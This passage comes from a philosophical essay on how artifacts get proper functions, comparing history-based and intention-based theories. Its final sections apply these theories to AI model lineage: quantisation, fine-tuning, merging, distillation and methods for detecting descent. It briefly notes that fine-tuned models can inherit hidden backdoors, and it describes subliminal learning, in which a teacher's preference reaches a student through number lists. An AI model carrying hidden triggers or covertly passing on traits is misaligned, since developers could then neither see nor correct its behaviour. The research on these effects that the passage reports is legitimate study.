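According to MacIntyre, the philosopher Tim Lewens also stresses further differences between natural selection and human choice. Natural selection requires competing types, whereas a person can choose something with no competitor. A person can also choose an object for an ability it only seems to have. Natural selection concerns changes in a whole population, while one company can withdraw a product with a single decision.

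Success doesn't always lead to reproduction, either. Bamford's example is a supervised injecting centre for drug users in Sydney, which may well have saved lives but was still Australia's only established one after two decades. Nineteenth-century governments, by contrast, kept building penitentiaries even though these failed to make their inmates honest and industrious. Preston could reply that penitentiaries did succeed in confining people, which may explain their spread. If so, their proper function is more plausibly confinement than the moral improvement their founders hoped for.

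### Patterns of use and reproduction

Preston instead looks directly at how people reproduce and use things. Saborido and colleagues (2010), reviewing the volume that contains her 2009 chapter, say that she takes reproduction and use to be analogous in biology and culture. Her later book extends the approach to *material culture*, a term that covers things people use as well as things they make (Parente and Crelier 2015, *Beth Preston, A Philosophy of Material Culture*). A footpath shows why Preston prefers this wider category. People may make one deliberately or just by walking the same way every day, and they use both sorts of path in the same way. As MacIntyre points out, walkers also keep a path open without intending to, because a visible path attracts people whose walking maintains it.

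In that book, Preston says that an item has the proper function of producing an effect if that effect contributes to the best explanation of how people have used past items of the type, and if this use has contributed to the reproduction of such items. The definition no longer requires any item of the type to have actually produced the effect, so Preston can assign functions even to amulets that have never worked.

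Preston recommends working out what something is for by looking at where and under what conditions people acquire it, and above all at what they do with it afterwards. For the glazed plates that people buy to put under plants, she would look at how buyers use them and whether that use drives further production. If nearly all the demand comes from people with potted plants, the manufacturer's description of the plates as tableware doesn't add a second function, though it would on Millikan's account.

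Intentions still matter here, since people choose to buy plates, but Preston argues that these intentions have a history too. People form intentions to make plates in societies that already have plates, and nobody can plan to use a plate as a plant saucer without knowing of both plates and potted plants. Children grow up among things that already have functions, such as wastepaper baskets, and mostly learn what they are for by using them alongside competent adults. Preston therefore sees no point in asking whether the purpose or the proper function came first. In her words, "Both are produced and reproduced through the self-same social process." According to Allen, Preston also avoids starting from intentions because most work with artifacts is collaborative and has no single master intention behind it.

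Intentions still help determine which tools get reproduced. Bamford argues that people reproduce a tool because they expect it to be useful, and not simply because it was useful before. If a country is about to go metric, no one will keep making carpenters' rules marked only in inches just because they have long worked well. Past performance usually shapes such expectations, but when people expect something different, an account based on history explains less about why the next item exists.

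Bamford's best counterexample to Preston is the New York fire escape. From 1860, the city required large tenements to have outside balconies joined by stairs if they lacked a fireproof staircase indoors. Many of these escapes were blocked, badly built or too frightening to climb down. Tenants used them every day for storing things, drying washing and sleeping on hot nights. If actual use determined function, it seems that fire escapes would have these everyday uses as their function, rather than escape from fire.

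Preston's definition doesn't quite imply this, because people built more fire escapes to comply with building regulations, not because of the laundry. But she then has to explain why the function of fire escapes is escape, given how seldom anybody managed to escape by them. She could treat landlords installing them as a kind of use, and say that it makes sense only given the effect the regulations were meant to secure. This seems a reasonable answer, though it relies on the lawmakers' purpose. It also suggests that the people who cause a thing to be reproduced may not be the people who use it.

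### Parsons and Carlson's market formula

Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson turned Preston's approach into an explicit formula in *Functional Beauty* (2008). In their aesthetic theory, a thing can be beautiful by looking fit for its function, so the theory needs a definite way to say what that function is. According to Leddy's (2011) review of the book, they thought intentions were too messy to provide one.

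Parsons and Carlson say that a type of thing, *X*, has the proper function *F* if and only if:

1. Ancestors of present *X*s performed *F*.
2. Because they performed *F*, they succeeded in meeting some need or want in the marketplace.
3. This success led people to manufacture and distribute *X*s.
4. It happened in the recent past.
5. *X*s exist now because of it.

*Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* (Wittingslow 2024) explains that each part of the account replaces something in the biological theory. Similar earlier products replace biological ancestors, meeting a need or want replaces enhancing fitness, and manufacture, distribution or preservation replaces biological reproduction. The designer's intention does not help determine a product's function.

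The first two conditions require *F* to be a real effect that caused the success. A brand of chair that sold well because it was fashionable does not have the function of supporting the back just because it also did that. The marketplace condition includes wants as well as needs, so a product can have a function that does its buyers no good. By this formula, cigarettes would have the proper function of delivering nicotine if that is why earlier ones sold.

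Under the "recent past" condition, a thing can lose a function it once had, much as penguins' flippers can under Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith's appeal to recent selection. Play-Doh's success as a wallpaper cleaner no longer explains why shops stock it, so cleaning wallpaper is not its proper function now. The formula doesn't specify how far back the recent past extends. For a product that changes slowly, a decade or a century may give the same answer. For language models, a short period may include only competition between models that already do the same basic job, so the formula might count whatever gave the latest model an advantage as its function. A longer period includes models that differed much more from today's. Parsons and Carlson devised the formula for things like tools, buildings and clothes, so this problem comes from extending it to AI.

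Critics have focused on the claim that an artifact has at most one proper function at a time. Parsons and Carlson say that very high-heeled shoes are bad at their function, because shoes are for walking. In their view, people who admire the shoes must be attending to something other than function, such as colour or the look of the leg. Wittingslow replies that high heels have a second function under the same formula. Louis XIV wore them to look taller, courtiers wore them to show rank, and shoemakers produced more of them as a result. Showing status therefore meets the same conditions as walking does. The two functions even conflict, since high heels showed status partly by showing that the wearer did not need to walk.

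This objection seems right. Two effects can meet the five conditions at once, so the restriction to a single function has to come from somewhere else. Leddy notes that Parsons and Carlson later say that most clothes have important expressive or cultural functions. Parsons went further in a 2015 book, allowing that an artifact may have several proper functions if it does several things that lead to the reproduction of its type.

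Wittingslow's other example, a teapot that Kazimir Malevich designed in 1923, is less convincing. A Soviet state factory put it into production in 1930. When the manager complained that it poured badly, Malevich answered that it was not a teapot but the idea of a teapot. Wittingslow says the teapot had the proper functions of pouring tea and of being art, because it had ancestors that succeeded at each. But the factory soon stopped making it, and it is unclear that earlier artworks count as its ancestors in the way that earlier teapots do. The example mainly shows that an object's proper functions depend heavily on which older things we choose as its ancestors.

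Leddy raises a related worry about products that are only fairly new. Such a product has ancestors, but it may have a purpose they lacked, and the way they met people's needs won't reveal that purpose. He also points out that success is relative to a market. Avant-garde art can do very well among a few collectors and fail with everyone else. If one version of a product sells well to hospitals and another to schools, the formula may have to assign functions market by market. Some artifacts, such as the Sydney injecting centre, don't depend on a market in the ordinary sense.

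### Elder's copied kinds

The philosopher Crawford Elder uses the same kind of history to address whether types of artifact are as real as natural types. Some philosophers doubt this because artifacts seem to depend on how people think about them. Elder replies that many artifacts, like many natural things, belong to *copied kinds*. Members of a copied kind share a distinctive shape or make-up, a proper function and a historically proper place among other things. These features go together because some mechanism copies things of that shape when earlier ones have performed well.

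Elder's account treats a floor lamp much like a cat's whiskers. Both have a distinctive form and a particular position, whiskers on the body and lamps among the furniture. Cats inherit whiskers because earlier whiskers helped cats get around in the dark, and people copy lamps from household to household because earlier lamps did the same for people. Elder concludes that neither kind depends on anybody's opinion of it.

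Elder does not deny that lamp-makers have intentions. Like Preston, he thinks the history of copying began long before any particular maker set to work, and affects the product through the maker's movements: "it shapes his shaping." This account fits a craftsman who makes a traditional lamp better than it fits an inventor whose lamp is unlike any earlier one.

Elder thinks neckties have no proper function, so they don't qualify as copied kinds. He acknowledges that many familiar types of artifact fail to qualify for this reason, which is awkward for a theory meant to establish that artifacts are real. But neckties may have a proper function. If high heels can have the proper function of showing status, a necktie could have the function of making its wearer look respectable, as long as people kept making neckties because earlier ones had that effect.

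## Accounts based on intention and the cases that divide them

Elder and Preston treat a maker's intentions as part of a longer history of copying. Many philosophers think instead that the intention comes first, and that a tool is for whatever somebody means it to do, whether or not people later copy it.

### Intention as the source of function

Neander's theory is the simplest of this kind. It holds that choosing an object for some effect gives it a function at once. In her definition, which Bamford quotes, a thing's function is the purpose for which somebody designed it, made it, or merely put it in place or kept it there.

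The philosopher John Searle calls functions that come from people's purposes *agentive*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes a group of these, *status functions*, that have little to do with an object's physical structure. Gold ingots and bitcoin can both serve as money because people collectively accept them as money. One person can make a shoe serve as a hammer, but making a pebble serve as money takes collective acceptance. So an account based on intention can allow some functions to depend on a group rather than on one person.

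These theories easily explain why a new invention has a function. For example, the first zipper was for fastening clothes because its maker wanted it to do that. The theories also allow for malfunction. Baker points out in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009) that people make technical artifacts to attain goals, and that they can fail to attain those goals.

But intention may confer functions too easily. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, imagines somebody who says of a pen, "Let this be a thermometer!", and hangs it on the wall near a window. It is more plausible that this person has made nothing new than that they have made a faulty thermometer. Koslicki's point is about what kind of thing the pen is, but it also casts doubt on the idea that the pen is now for measuring temperature. Artiga suggests that the person must have some control over the object,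 so that nobody can turn the Eiffel Tower into a giant bird's nest just by deciding to. This requirement doesn't exclude the pen, because its owner has plenty of control over it.

*Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (Griffiths 1993) raises another problem, about the features of artifacts. Nearly every part of a car has a function. If a part's function is whatever it contributes to the car's intended use, then lucky accidents count as functions. If its function is only what somebody intended it to contribute, then features that nobody planned have no function. Griffiths describes a society in which people try various shapes for a tool over many generations. One shape works better because it balances the tool, so people copy it more and it becomes the norm, though they may never realise why it works. Griffiths thinks that balancing the tool is still the shape's proper function.

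People can also disagree about what a thing is for. In an example Koslicki discusses, Alexander Graham Bell intended the telephone as an aid for people who were hard of hearing, but later users used it to talk over long distances. It is hard to believe that telephones are still hearing aids. The philosopher Simon Evnine replies that people who deliberately use a thing against its existing norms can create a new kind of thing, if their practice takes hold. This keeps function tied to a creator's intention. But whether the practice takes hold depends on what other people do, so Evnine's account also relies on much of the social history that Preston emphasises.

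### Use plans and the ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, defend a more elaborate version of the view that intention comes first. They begin as engineers might, with a specification. They list four *desiderata*, or requirements, for a theory of artifacts:

1. It should allow artifacts a limited number of lasting proper functions as well as more temporary accidental ones.
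2. It should include a notion of proper function that allows for malfunction.
3. It should require some support for ascribing a function to an artifact, even if the artifact is broken or has the function only briefly.
4. It should ascribe the intuitively correct functions to innovative artifacts.

The first requirement reflects how people treat different uses. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb is common and at most mildly frowned upon, while driving a car into a shop front is a crime. Product warranties often exclude improper use, which shows that other uses are possible and that manufacturers don't treat them all alike. The third requirement is meant to rule out far-fetched functions, such as a tea bag having the function of taking somebody to the moon. Houkes and Vermaas admit that their choice of requirements is somewhat arbitrary, and invite critics to propose a different list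 and a theory that satisfies it.

They had used an earlier version of the list to argue that theories that rely on copying fail the fourth requirement, because an innovative artifact has no ancestors to inherit a function from.

Their own proposal is the *ICE theory*, named after intention, causal role and evolution. It starts from a *use plan*, which is a series of considered actions that somebody takes to reach a goal, at least some of which involve handling objects. Putting water in a coffee pot and grounds in a filter belong to a use plan for making coffee. In the formulation that Houkes and Vermaas (2009) give in *Produced to Use*, a person justifiably ascribes the capacity to do *F* to an object as its function, relative to a use plan and to some account of how things work, when three conditions hold:

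- **Intention:** The person believes that the object can do *F*, and that the plan achieves its goal partly because the object can do *F*.
- **Causal role:** The person can justify these beliefs on the basis of the account.
- **Evolution:** The person has communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

A buyer who reads the instructions for a coffee filter can ascribe to it the function of holding back the grounds, because the plan for using it relies on this capacity, the buyer can explain why paper lets water through but not coffee grounds, and the plan came from a designer. Making noise is not a function of cars, because the plan that designers pass on to drivers doesn't rely on it. "Evolution" here means that people pass plans on to each other, and has little to do with selection.

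The term "designer" is also broad in this theory. It covers Bell, the engineers who adapted telephones for general communication, and even a parent who first thinks of using a telephone to listen in on a sleeping child.

Artiga notes that the ICE theory explains when people are justified in ascribing a function to a thing, rather than what it is for the thing to have one. It is therefore not a direct rival to Millikan's account. An object could have a function that nobody yet has grounds to ascribe to it, and people could be wrong about its function despite having good grounds.

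Bamford, who also thinks that function is intended use, objects that use plans are too narrow. Babies don't follow a plan for using their clothes, and people on a fire escape may be too panicked to follow one. The lighting of a play is meant to affect the audience, but the audience enjoys it without carrying out any plan for the lights. In some of these cases somebody else, such as a parent or a stage manager, carries out the plan. But Bamford also argues that a use plan is part of a designer's answer to a *brief*, a statement of what the client wants, so the function can't come from the plan.

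### Preston's reply

In "Of Marigold Beer", Preston argues that theories based on intention, including the one proposed alongside the list of requirements, fail the first requirement on that list. Since she sees no good reason to favour designers' intentions over users', she thinks these theories would make standing on a chair as much a proper function of chairs as sitting on one.

She suspects that the list is inconsistent because no theory can meet both the first and fourth requirements. She would keep the first because it preserves the social side of what artifacts are for.

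Houkes and Vermaas revised their theory considerably after this exchange. In *Produced to Use*, they define proper use as carrying out a plan that has become a social institution, typically because socially acknowledged designers constructed it and passed it on. On this definition, sitting on a chair is proper use and standing on it is not, even though both may be rational. The difference lies in the plan's social standing, not in the intentions behind it. A professional's prototype might then come with a plan for proper use from the start, whereas the same device from an unknown amateur would need to gain recognition first. Preston was probably wrong that intention-based theories cannot draw the distinction, but this way of drawing it supports her claim that proper function is a social matter.

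Bamford instead thinks designers' intentions matter more because designers have an obligation to their users, not because they have any special privilege. A fire escape is for escaping from fire because the occupants will want to use it that way if there is a fire, and the design brief specifies this. This account works well for architects with clients, but less well when users come to want something the designer never considered, as they did with the telephone.

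### Selection among imagined designs

Griffiths tries to keep a selection-based account that also covers the role of inventors. He argues that designs compete before anyone builds them, because a designer considers several alternatives and chooses the one that seems best able to do the job. Only some alternatives are available, much as only some variants exist in a biological population. Maori canoe designers, for instance, never had to reject the winged keel, because nobody had thought of it.

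For Griffiths, an artifact's "fitness" is its tendency to be reproduced, not how well it works. He agrees that an artifact's function is usually its intended use, but only because being able to serve that use makes people likely to reproduce it. People who develop a tool by trial and error choose between actual tools based on how they performed, while people who design something new choose between imagined ones. His account therefore covers both the balanced tool that nobody understood and the first zipper.

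The tapered tail of an old racing car is a test case for this account. Designers added such tails to reduce drag, but their theory was false, and neither this tail nor any earlier one reduced drag. Griffiths replies that the selection took place in an imagined environment made up of the designer's beliefs, and that the tail did perform its function, "but only in the mind of its designer."

This seems to concede most of what Neander wants. A belief about drag can cause somebody to build a tail, but an imagined reduction in drag can't. In such cases, "selection" means choosing something for what one expects it to do. Griffiths accepts that he has no unified theory of proper functions, because biological functions always depend on actual events.

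He illustrates the contrast with pigeons. Suppose breeders select for long tails because they wrongly believe that long-tailed pigeons fly faster. As an artifact, the tail has the function of making the bird faster, but as a biological trait its function is to fool people into thinking it useful, since that is the effect that actually made long tails spread. So even when people do all the selecting, what they select a thing for can differ from the effect that makes it succeed.

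### Four hard cases

The case of *the first zipper* separates theories that require a history for function from those that don't. Artiga asks us to imagine the zipper's inventor, Otto Gideon Sundback, with an early prototype that doesn't work yet. It seems natural for Sundback to say that the prototype is for fastening clothes. Neander and Griffiths can agree, and so can Millikan, who would give it a derived function. On Preston's view, a failed prototype has no function of any kind.

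The *nazar* is an eye-shaped amulet that people around the world use for protection against the evil eye. Assuming that there is no evil eye, protecting against it is a *phantom function*, one that people ascribe to a kind of thing that has never been able to perform it. Such functions are common. Artiga gives the example of Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy whose makers dilute duck liver and heart to about one part in 10⁴⁰⁰ parts of water. When scientists object that it cannot treat illness, they take for granted that it is for treating illness.

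Nazars don't spread because they repel the evil eye, so on a strict theory of copying for past success they can't have that function. Preston's later definition, on which a thing's function is the effect that best explains its use and reproduction, avoids this result. Bamford objects with the example of baldness lotions, which no more made hair grow than they made men taller. Hair growth is relevant because people bought and sold the lotions in the hope of it, so he thinks the explanation rests on intention. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, adds that Preston's later definition can't explain why an amulet is *supposed* to do something. Holm also thinks it is inconsistent with her account of prototypes, whose copies gain a proper function through successful performance.

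Glenn Parsons, on the other hand, argues in *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* that a theory based on reproduction can handle these cases. One way would be to look for something that amulets really do. If nazars comfort their wearers, and people keep making them for that reason, comforting people could be a direct proper function in Millikan's sense. But most wearers probably feel comforted because they think the amulet protects them, so we can't explain the comfort without mentioning the evil eye.

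Preston also has a partial reply to Bamford. As Artiga reports, she argues that people sometimes reproduce things such as amulets out of tradition or deference to authority, without believing that they work or intending to use them for their supposed purpose. In these cases, what current makers believe or intend may not determine what an amulet is for. Koslicki goes further and suggests that everybody involved could be wrong, and that amulets might really be jewellery. This would fit her view that an artifact's nature can conflict with the attitudes of both its makers and its users.

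*The bug zapper* is less clear-cut. People buy it to reduce the number of mosquitoes, but Artiga cites Preston's report that it is not very good at this and might even increase the number nearby. It does kill other insects. According to Koslicki, Preston changed her mind about this case. In 1998 she held that function follows successful performance, so a zapper could have the proper function of killing other insects but not mosquitoes. On her 2013 definition, killing mosquitoes can be its function because that effect makes sense of how people use it. The 1998 answer better describes what the device does, but buyers would complain that it fails to kill mosquitoes, which fits the 2013 answer better.

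The totem pole is a problem for theories based on intention. Artiga says that it strengthens the group's identity, although nobody in the group consciously intends this. This is its *latent function*, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for consequences that help a system adapt or adjust but that nobody intends or recognises. If functions come only from intentions, the pole can't have the function of strengthening the group's identity.

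Merton's definition of a latent function doesn't require the effect to explain why people keep making the thing, so a latent function could be no more than a system function. Showing that group identity is a *proper* function of totem poles would require showing that this effect led to more poles. Perhaps groups with a strong identity lasted longer and kept carving, or perhaps people valued the feeling of belonging at a pole-raising without connecting it with the pole. Artiga assumes that the effect accounts for the poles' reproduction, but doesn't give evidence of how.

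The following table applies four of the theories to these cases. Some of the verdicts are extensions, since not every theorist discusses every case.

| Supposed function | Neander | ICE theory | Griffiths | Preston's later definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First zipper: fastening clothes | Yes | Yes, if the inventor could justify the plan and passed it on | Yes, through choice among imagined designs | No proper function, but a system function if it works |
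| Nazar: warding off the evil eye | Yes | Doubtful, since the belief needs justification | Yes, in its makers' imagined environment | Yes |
| Bug zapper: reducing mosquitoes | Yes | Only for people with good grounds to think it works | Yes, if its designers believed it would | Yes |
| Totem pole: strengthening group identity | No | No, since no use plan relies on it | Yes, if this effect led to more poles | Yes, on the same condition |

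### Artiga's Dual-Aspect Theory

Artiga notices that the two kinds of theory fail on different cases. Intention can account for zippers and amulets, and copying can account for totem poles. He therefore combines them. On his *Dual-Aspect Theory*, an object's effect *F* is a paradigm case of artifact function if and only if:

1. The object belongs to a type that people have reproduced at least partly because things of that type did *F*.
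2. Somebody with control over the object designs it, produces it or intends to use it to do *F*.

A hammer's function of driving nails meets both conditions. An effect that meets only one is still a function, but a marginal one. For example, an amulet's function of protecting its wearer meets only the second condition, while a totem pole's function of strengthening group identity meets only the first. An effect that meets neither, such as a rock happening to block the wind, isn't a function.

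The first condition is weaker than Millikan's. She requires a comparison with things that lacked the relevant feature, but Artiga thinks his umbrella would have the same function even if no other type of umbrella had ever existed. People often copy a thing because it is useful, without comparing it with a rival.

Artiga presents this as a theory of one property that has clearer and less clear cases. Millikan's account seems to give an umbrella the function of keeping off rain twice, once from copying and once from its maker's intention, whereas Artiga gives it this function once, with two aspects. He compares function to the concept of a bird, which covers penguins and emus even though they are not central examples. The theory gives results that a simple list of functions doesn't, though a critic could still say that "either condition is enough" just joins two theories with an "or". For example,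 when people buy plates to put under plants, catching water would be the paradigm function, since buyers intend it and it leads to further production. Holding food would be at most marginal if only the manufacturer still thinks of the plates as tableware.

Artiga argues that marginal functions explain less than paradigm ones. If we know that an umbrella is for keeping off rain, we can predict a lot about its shape, whereas an amulet against the evil eye could look like almost anything. The people who make and use totem poles don't know their function, which is unusual for an artifact. These are good reasons to treat amulets and totem poles as unusual, but they don't apply to the first zipper. Its function explains its interlocking teeth just as well as it explains the teeth of any later zipper, yet Artiga's theory counts that function as marginal because nobody had reproduced the zipper.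 Perhaps amulets are marginal because they can't work, rather than because their function comes only from an intention.

### People do the copying

Hearts develop without anybody wanting them, but each new plate exists because somebody decided to make or order it. Bamford thinks this undermines the comparison with biology. Selection in nature depends on reproduction, whereas people copy an artifact because they have decided it is worth producing. If intention is always involved, it may seem pointless to explain an artifact's function by anything else.

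Preston and Elder agree that intentions are always involved but disagree about what follows from this. An intention can be part of the mechanism by which people copy things without its content determining what those things are for. The people who copied the balanced tool intended to make a good tool, and without that intention there would have been no more tools of that shape. But none of them intended the shape to balance the tool, and balance explains why the shape spread. The same distinction would apply to AI models. Developers decide what to train and release, but the effects that influenced those decisions need not be the ones they had in mind.

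In other cases, the content of an intention does explain the copies. Bamford gives the example of Australia's building code, which sets a minimum total width for the exits from an open spectator stand. The minimum is 1.25 metres for a stand that holds 120 people and 3 metres for one that holds 280. The code covers sizes of stand that perhaps nobody has ever built, so these widths can't all have become standard because crowds escaped through earlier exits of the same width. Builders reproduce them because regulators have judged that they will let people out in time. Earlier failures helped inform that judgement, so history is part of the explanation, but it affects the exits through what the regulators want them to do.

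## What is copied from one AI model to the next

If an artifact's function comes from its history, the artifact needs ancestors. An AI model's ancestors are harder to identify than those of a plate or a screwdriver, because developers pass on weights, data, training methods and outputs in different combinations. Millikan's test for copying is whether a different original would have produced a correspondingly different copy. Neither Millikan nor Preston applied their accounts to AI models, so using the test here extends their work.

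### Exact and compressed copies

The simplest thing to copy is the file of weights. Every server that runs a given chatbot loads the same numbers, and so does anyone who downloads an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the weights. If the original file had contained a different number, every copy would contain it too. Copies of a weight file therefore form a first-order reproductively established family, as photocopies of a page do.

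People also make compressed copies through *quantisation*, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), conversions like this make up a large part of the reuse on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. The copies stay very close to their originals. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) sampled weights from the same positions in the language model Mistral-7B and a quantised version of it. The two samples had a similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

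If all the servers load their weights from one master file, the copies that pleased users last week are siblings of the copies running today, like screwdrivers from one production line. Their success may explain why the company keeps making copies, but Millikan's definition requires some *ancestor* to have had the effect. The developer presumably tested the master weights, or something they were copied from, before release, so there is usually an ancestor that had the effect, though perhaps only on testers.

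### Fine-tuned and merged descendants

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, and *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what it typically keeps. Most of its knowledge comes from the parent, as do its way of splitting text into pieces, its associations and cultural defaults, and its licence terms. It can also inherit things nobody sees, such as memorised training data or a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

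*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports an experiment that comes close to testing Millikan's condition directly. The experiment swapped the sets of instructions and answers used to fine-tune base models with different pre-training, then measured the models' cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. The results grouped mainly by base model and much less by fine-tuning data, so copies of different originals differed even when they were fine-tuned on the same data.

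Weights show the same pattern. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) pre-trained ten image-recognition models and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. The average distance between a fine-tuned model's weights and its parent's was 325, compared with 2,753 between two pre-trained models.

A child model doesn't copy its parent in every respect. If a base model rambles and its fine-tuned child answers politely, the politeness came from the fine-tuning data. It can still become an inherited trait in the next generation if somebody fine-tunes the polite model for another task and the politeness survives. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) use what a model keeps and loses in fine-tuning to check claims of descent. They test whether the child's remaining knowledge, combined with the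 knowledge accounted for by the change in weights, adds up to the supposed parent's knowledge.

A model can also have several parents. Developers *merge* models by combining their weights, often in something close to a weighted average. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the parents' proportions from one merged model, to within 0.011 of the published values. Changing either parent would have changed the merged model, so it is a partial reproduction of both.

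### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied such relationships by collecting the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and building family trees from the tags that name a model's parent. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members across five generations. IBM's base model has eighteen children, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantised. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

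Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by treating each model's metadata as a rough counterpart to DNA. The metadata is a short structured text that gives details such as the model's licence, languages and task. They counted how often each term appeared in it, gave rarer terms more weight, and compared the resulting lists of numbers. They used only fine-tuning links for this analysis because quantised models seldom have descendants and merged models have more than one parent.

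Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. If each child inherited its parent's traits with a few random changes, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would have changed in its own way. Laufer and colleagues infer that the changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. Some of the effect may come from the site's record-keeping, since siblings carry a tag naming their shared parent, and the parent lacks that tag.

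The direction of change is clearest for individual traits:

- **Licences:** About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent. Changes tended to run from restrictive or commercial licences, such as those for Google's Gemma models, towards more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms.
- **Languages:** Parents often listed many languages. Their children listed fewer, and increasingly just English.
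- **Documentation:** A child's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

All of these traits are metadata, not behaviour. Changing the licence on a model's page doesn't change the model's answers, and a model listed as English-only may still write good French. The study is strong evidence that open models have branching lines of descent, but it provides little evidence about which abilities are inherited. It also covers only relationships that people recorded on a site for public models.

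### Reading descent from the models themselves

Records of descent are often missing. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an estimate that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Parentage is sometimes disputed too. In July 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A statistical pattern in the weights had a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim.

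Researchers who want to settle such cases have to tell inherited similarity from the similarity that any two trained networks have. This is the problem of the driftwood that looks like an oar. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, offer one solution for models built from *residual blocks*, each of which adds a correction to the signal passing through it. Multiplying the weight matrices within a block gives a square matrix *M*. In trained networks of this type, *M* tends to have a large component along the identity matrix *I*, whether or not the networks are related. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract that component:

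*E* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*.

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *M*, and *d* is the number of rows in *M*. The remainder, *E*, is specific to a line of descent. The score for two models is the average similarity of the remainders across their matched blocks, and in practice it falls between about 0 and 1.

In tests on small language models, fine-tuned descendants scored 0.98 on average and independently trained models 0.003. The chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which was fine-tuned from the base model, scored 0.995 against it. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336, and seven independently trained models with the same architecture all scored below 0.001. The method can therefore detect a common ancestor even after considerable change, though it can't show which of two models came first.

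Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer which model descends from which without looking at weights. Fine-tuning a model on some examples makes it assign them a higher probability, and models later fine-tuned from it keep part of that increase. A child should therefore show traces of its parent's training, but the parent should show none of the child's. In 25 small family trees, Ogawa and colleagues identified the right parent 74% of the time when they could use the actual training examples, compared with at most 17% for guessing.

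Close siblings are harder to place. When Falk and colleagues tried an existing weight-based method on their image models, it ordered successive stages of a single training run well, but it recovered few of the correct links when siblings differed in small ways, such as the random seed used in fine-tuning.

### New models from old recipes

Developers also train new models from random starting weights while reusing the data, code and methods behind an earlier model. We can call these a *recipe*. The new model inherits none of the old one's weights, and some researchers don't count this as descent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) recorded a model as derived only if it took another model's weights, not if it merely used the same architecture or code.

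Models that share a recipe can resemble each other internally. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models by measuring how the overall magnitude of each layer's weights varies from the first layer to the last. Models of different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, tended to have more similar profiles than models of independent origin. Models in a series share both an architecture and a training process, so the comparison doesn't show which accounts for the similarity.

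On Millikan's account, AI models seem most comparable to hearts, and the datasets and code used to make them to genes. Developers copy datasets and code directly, so these form first-order families, as genes do. The resulting models could form a higher-order family, provided that the datasets and code have the function of producing models of that sort. Just as a child doesn't inherit a scar on its mother's heart, a quirk that one model gets from its random starting weights won't reappear in the next model made from the same data and code. A quirk that comes from the data probably will.

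If the training recipe is fixed, a different earlier model would not have led to a different new one, because the old model plays no part in the new one's training. But if users liked an old model's brief answers, the developer may deliberately train the next one to be brief, much as a toolmaker looks at an old screwdriver before making another. Brevity can then be copied through what people notice and decide, even if they replace all the data. Because the developer also intends the new model to be brief, its brevity could have both a direct and a derived function.

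### Distillation

In distillation, the *student* model may start from random weights, so it gets only outputs to imitate from its *teacher*. When Thakur and Khoury trained students this way, the students agreed with their teachers slightly more often than before, but their weights scored 0.002 for shared ancestry, about the same as unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir likewise treat distillation as undetectable from weights.

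A student trained from scratch isn't a descendant of its teacher by their standards, but it can be by Millikan's, because her definition doesn't require any material to pass from the original to the copy. A photocopy, for example, contains none of the original's ink. If the teacher had given different answers, the student would have learned different ones, so it reproduces the teacher in whatever respects it has learned to imitate. Several models linked by repeated distillation could form a first-order family for one style of answering, even if their weights had nothing in common.

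### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that its training data never mention. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
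2. They throw out any continuation that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

In some cases, the student names cats much more often than it did before. Other students trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference for cats don't acquire one. This is another good test of Millikan's condition, because the experimenters change one trait of the original and see whether the copy changes with it.

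*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a *steering vector*, a consistent shift in a model's internal activity. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity, which slightly alters the numbers it produces. Learning to produce those numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction, and if the student is built on the same model as the teacher, this shift also makes it favour cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it generated numbers, the effect almost disappeared. A different model represents cats differently, so the same numbers may not have this effect on it.

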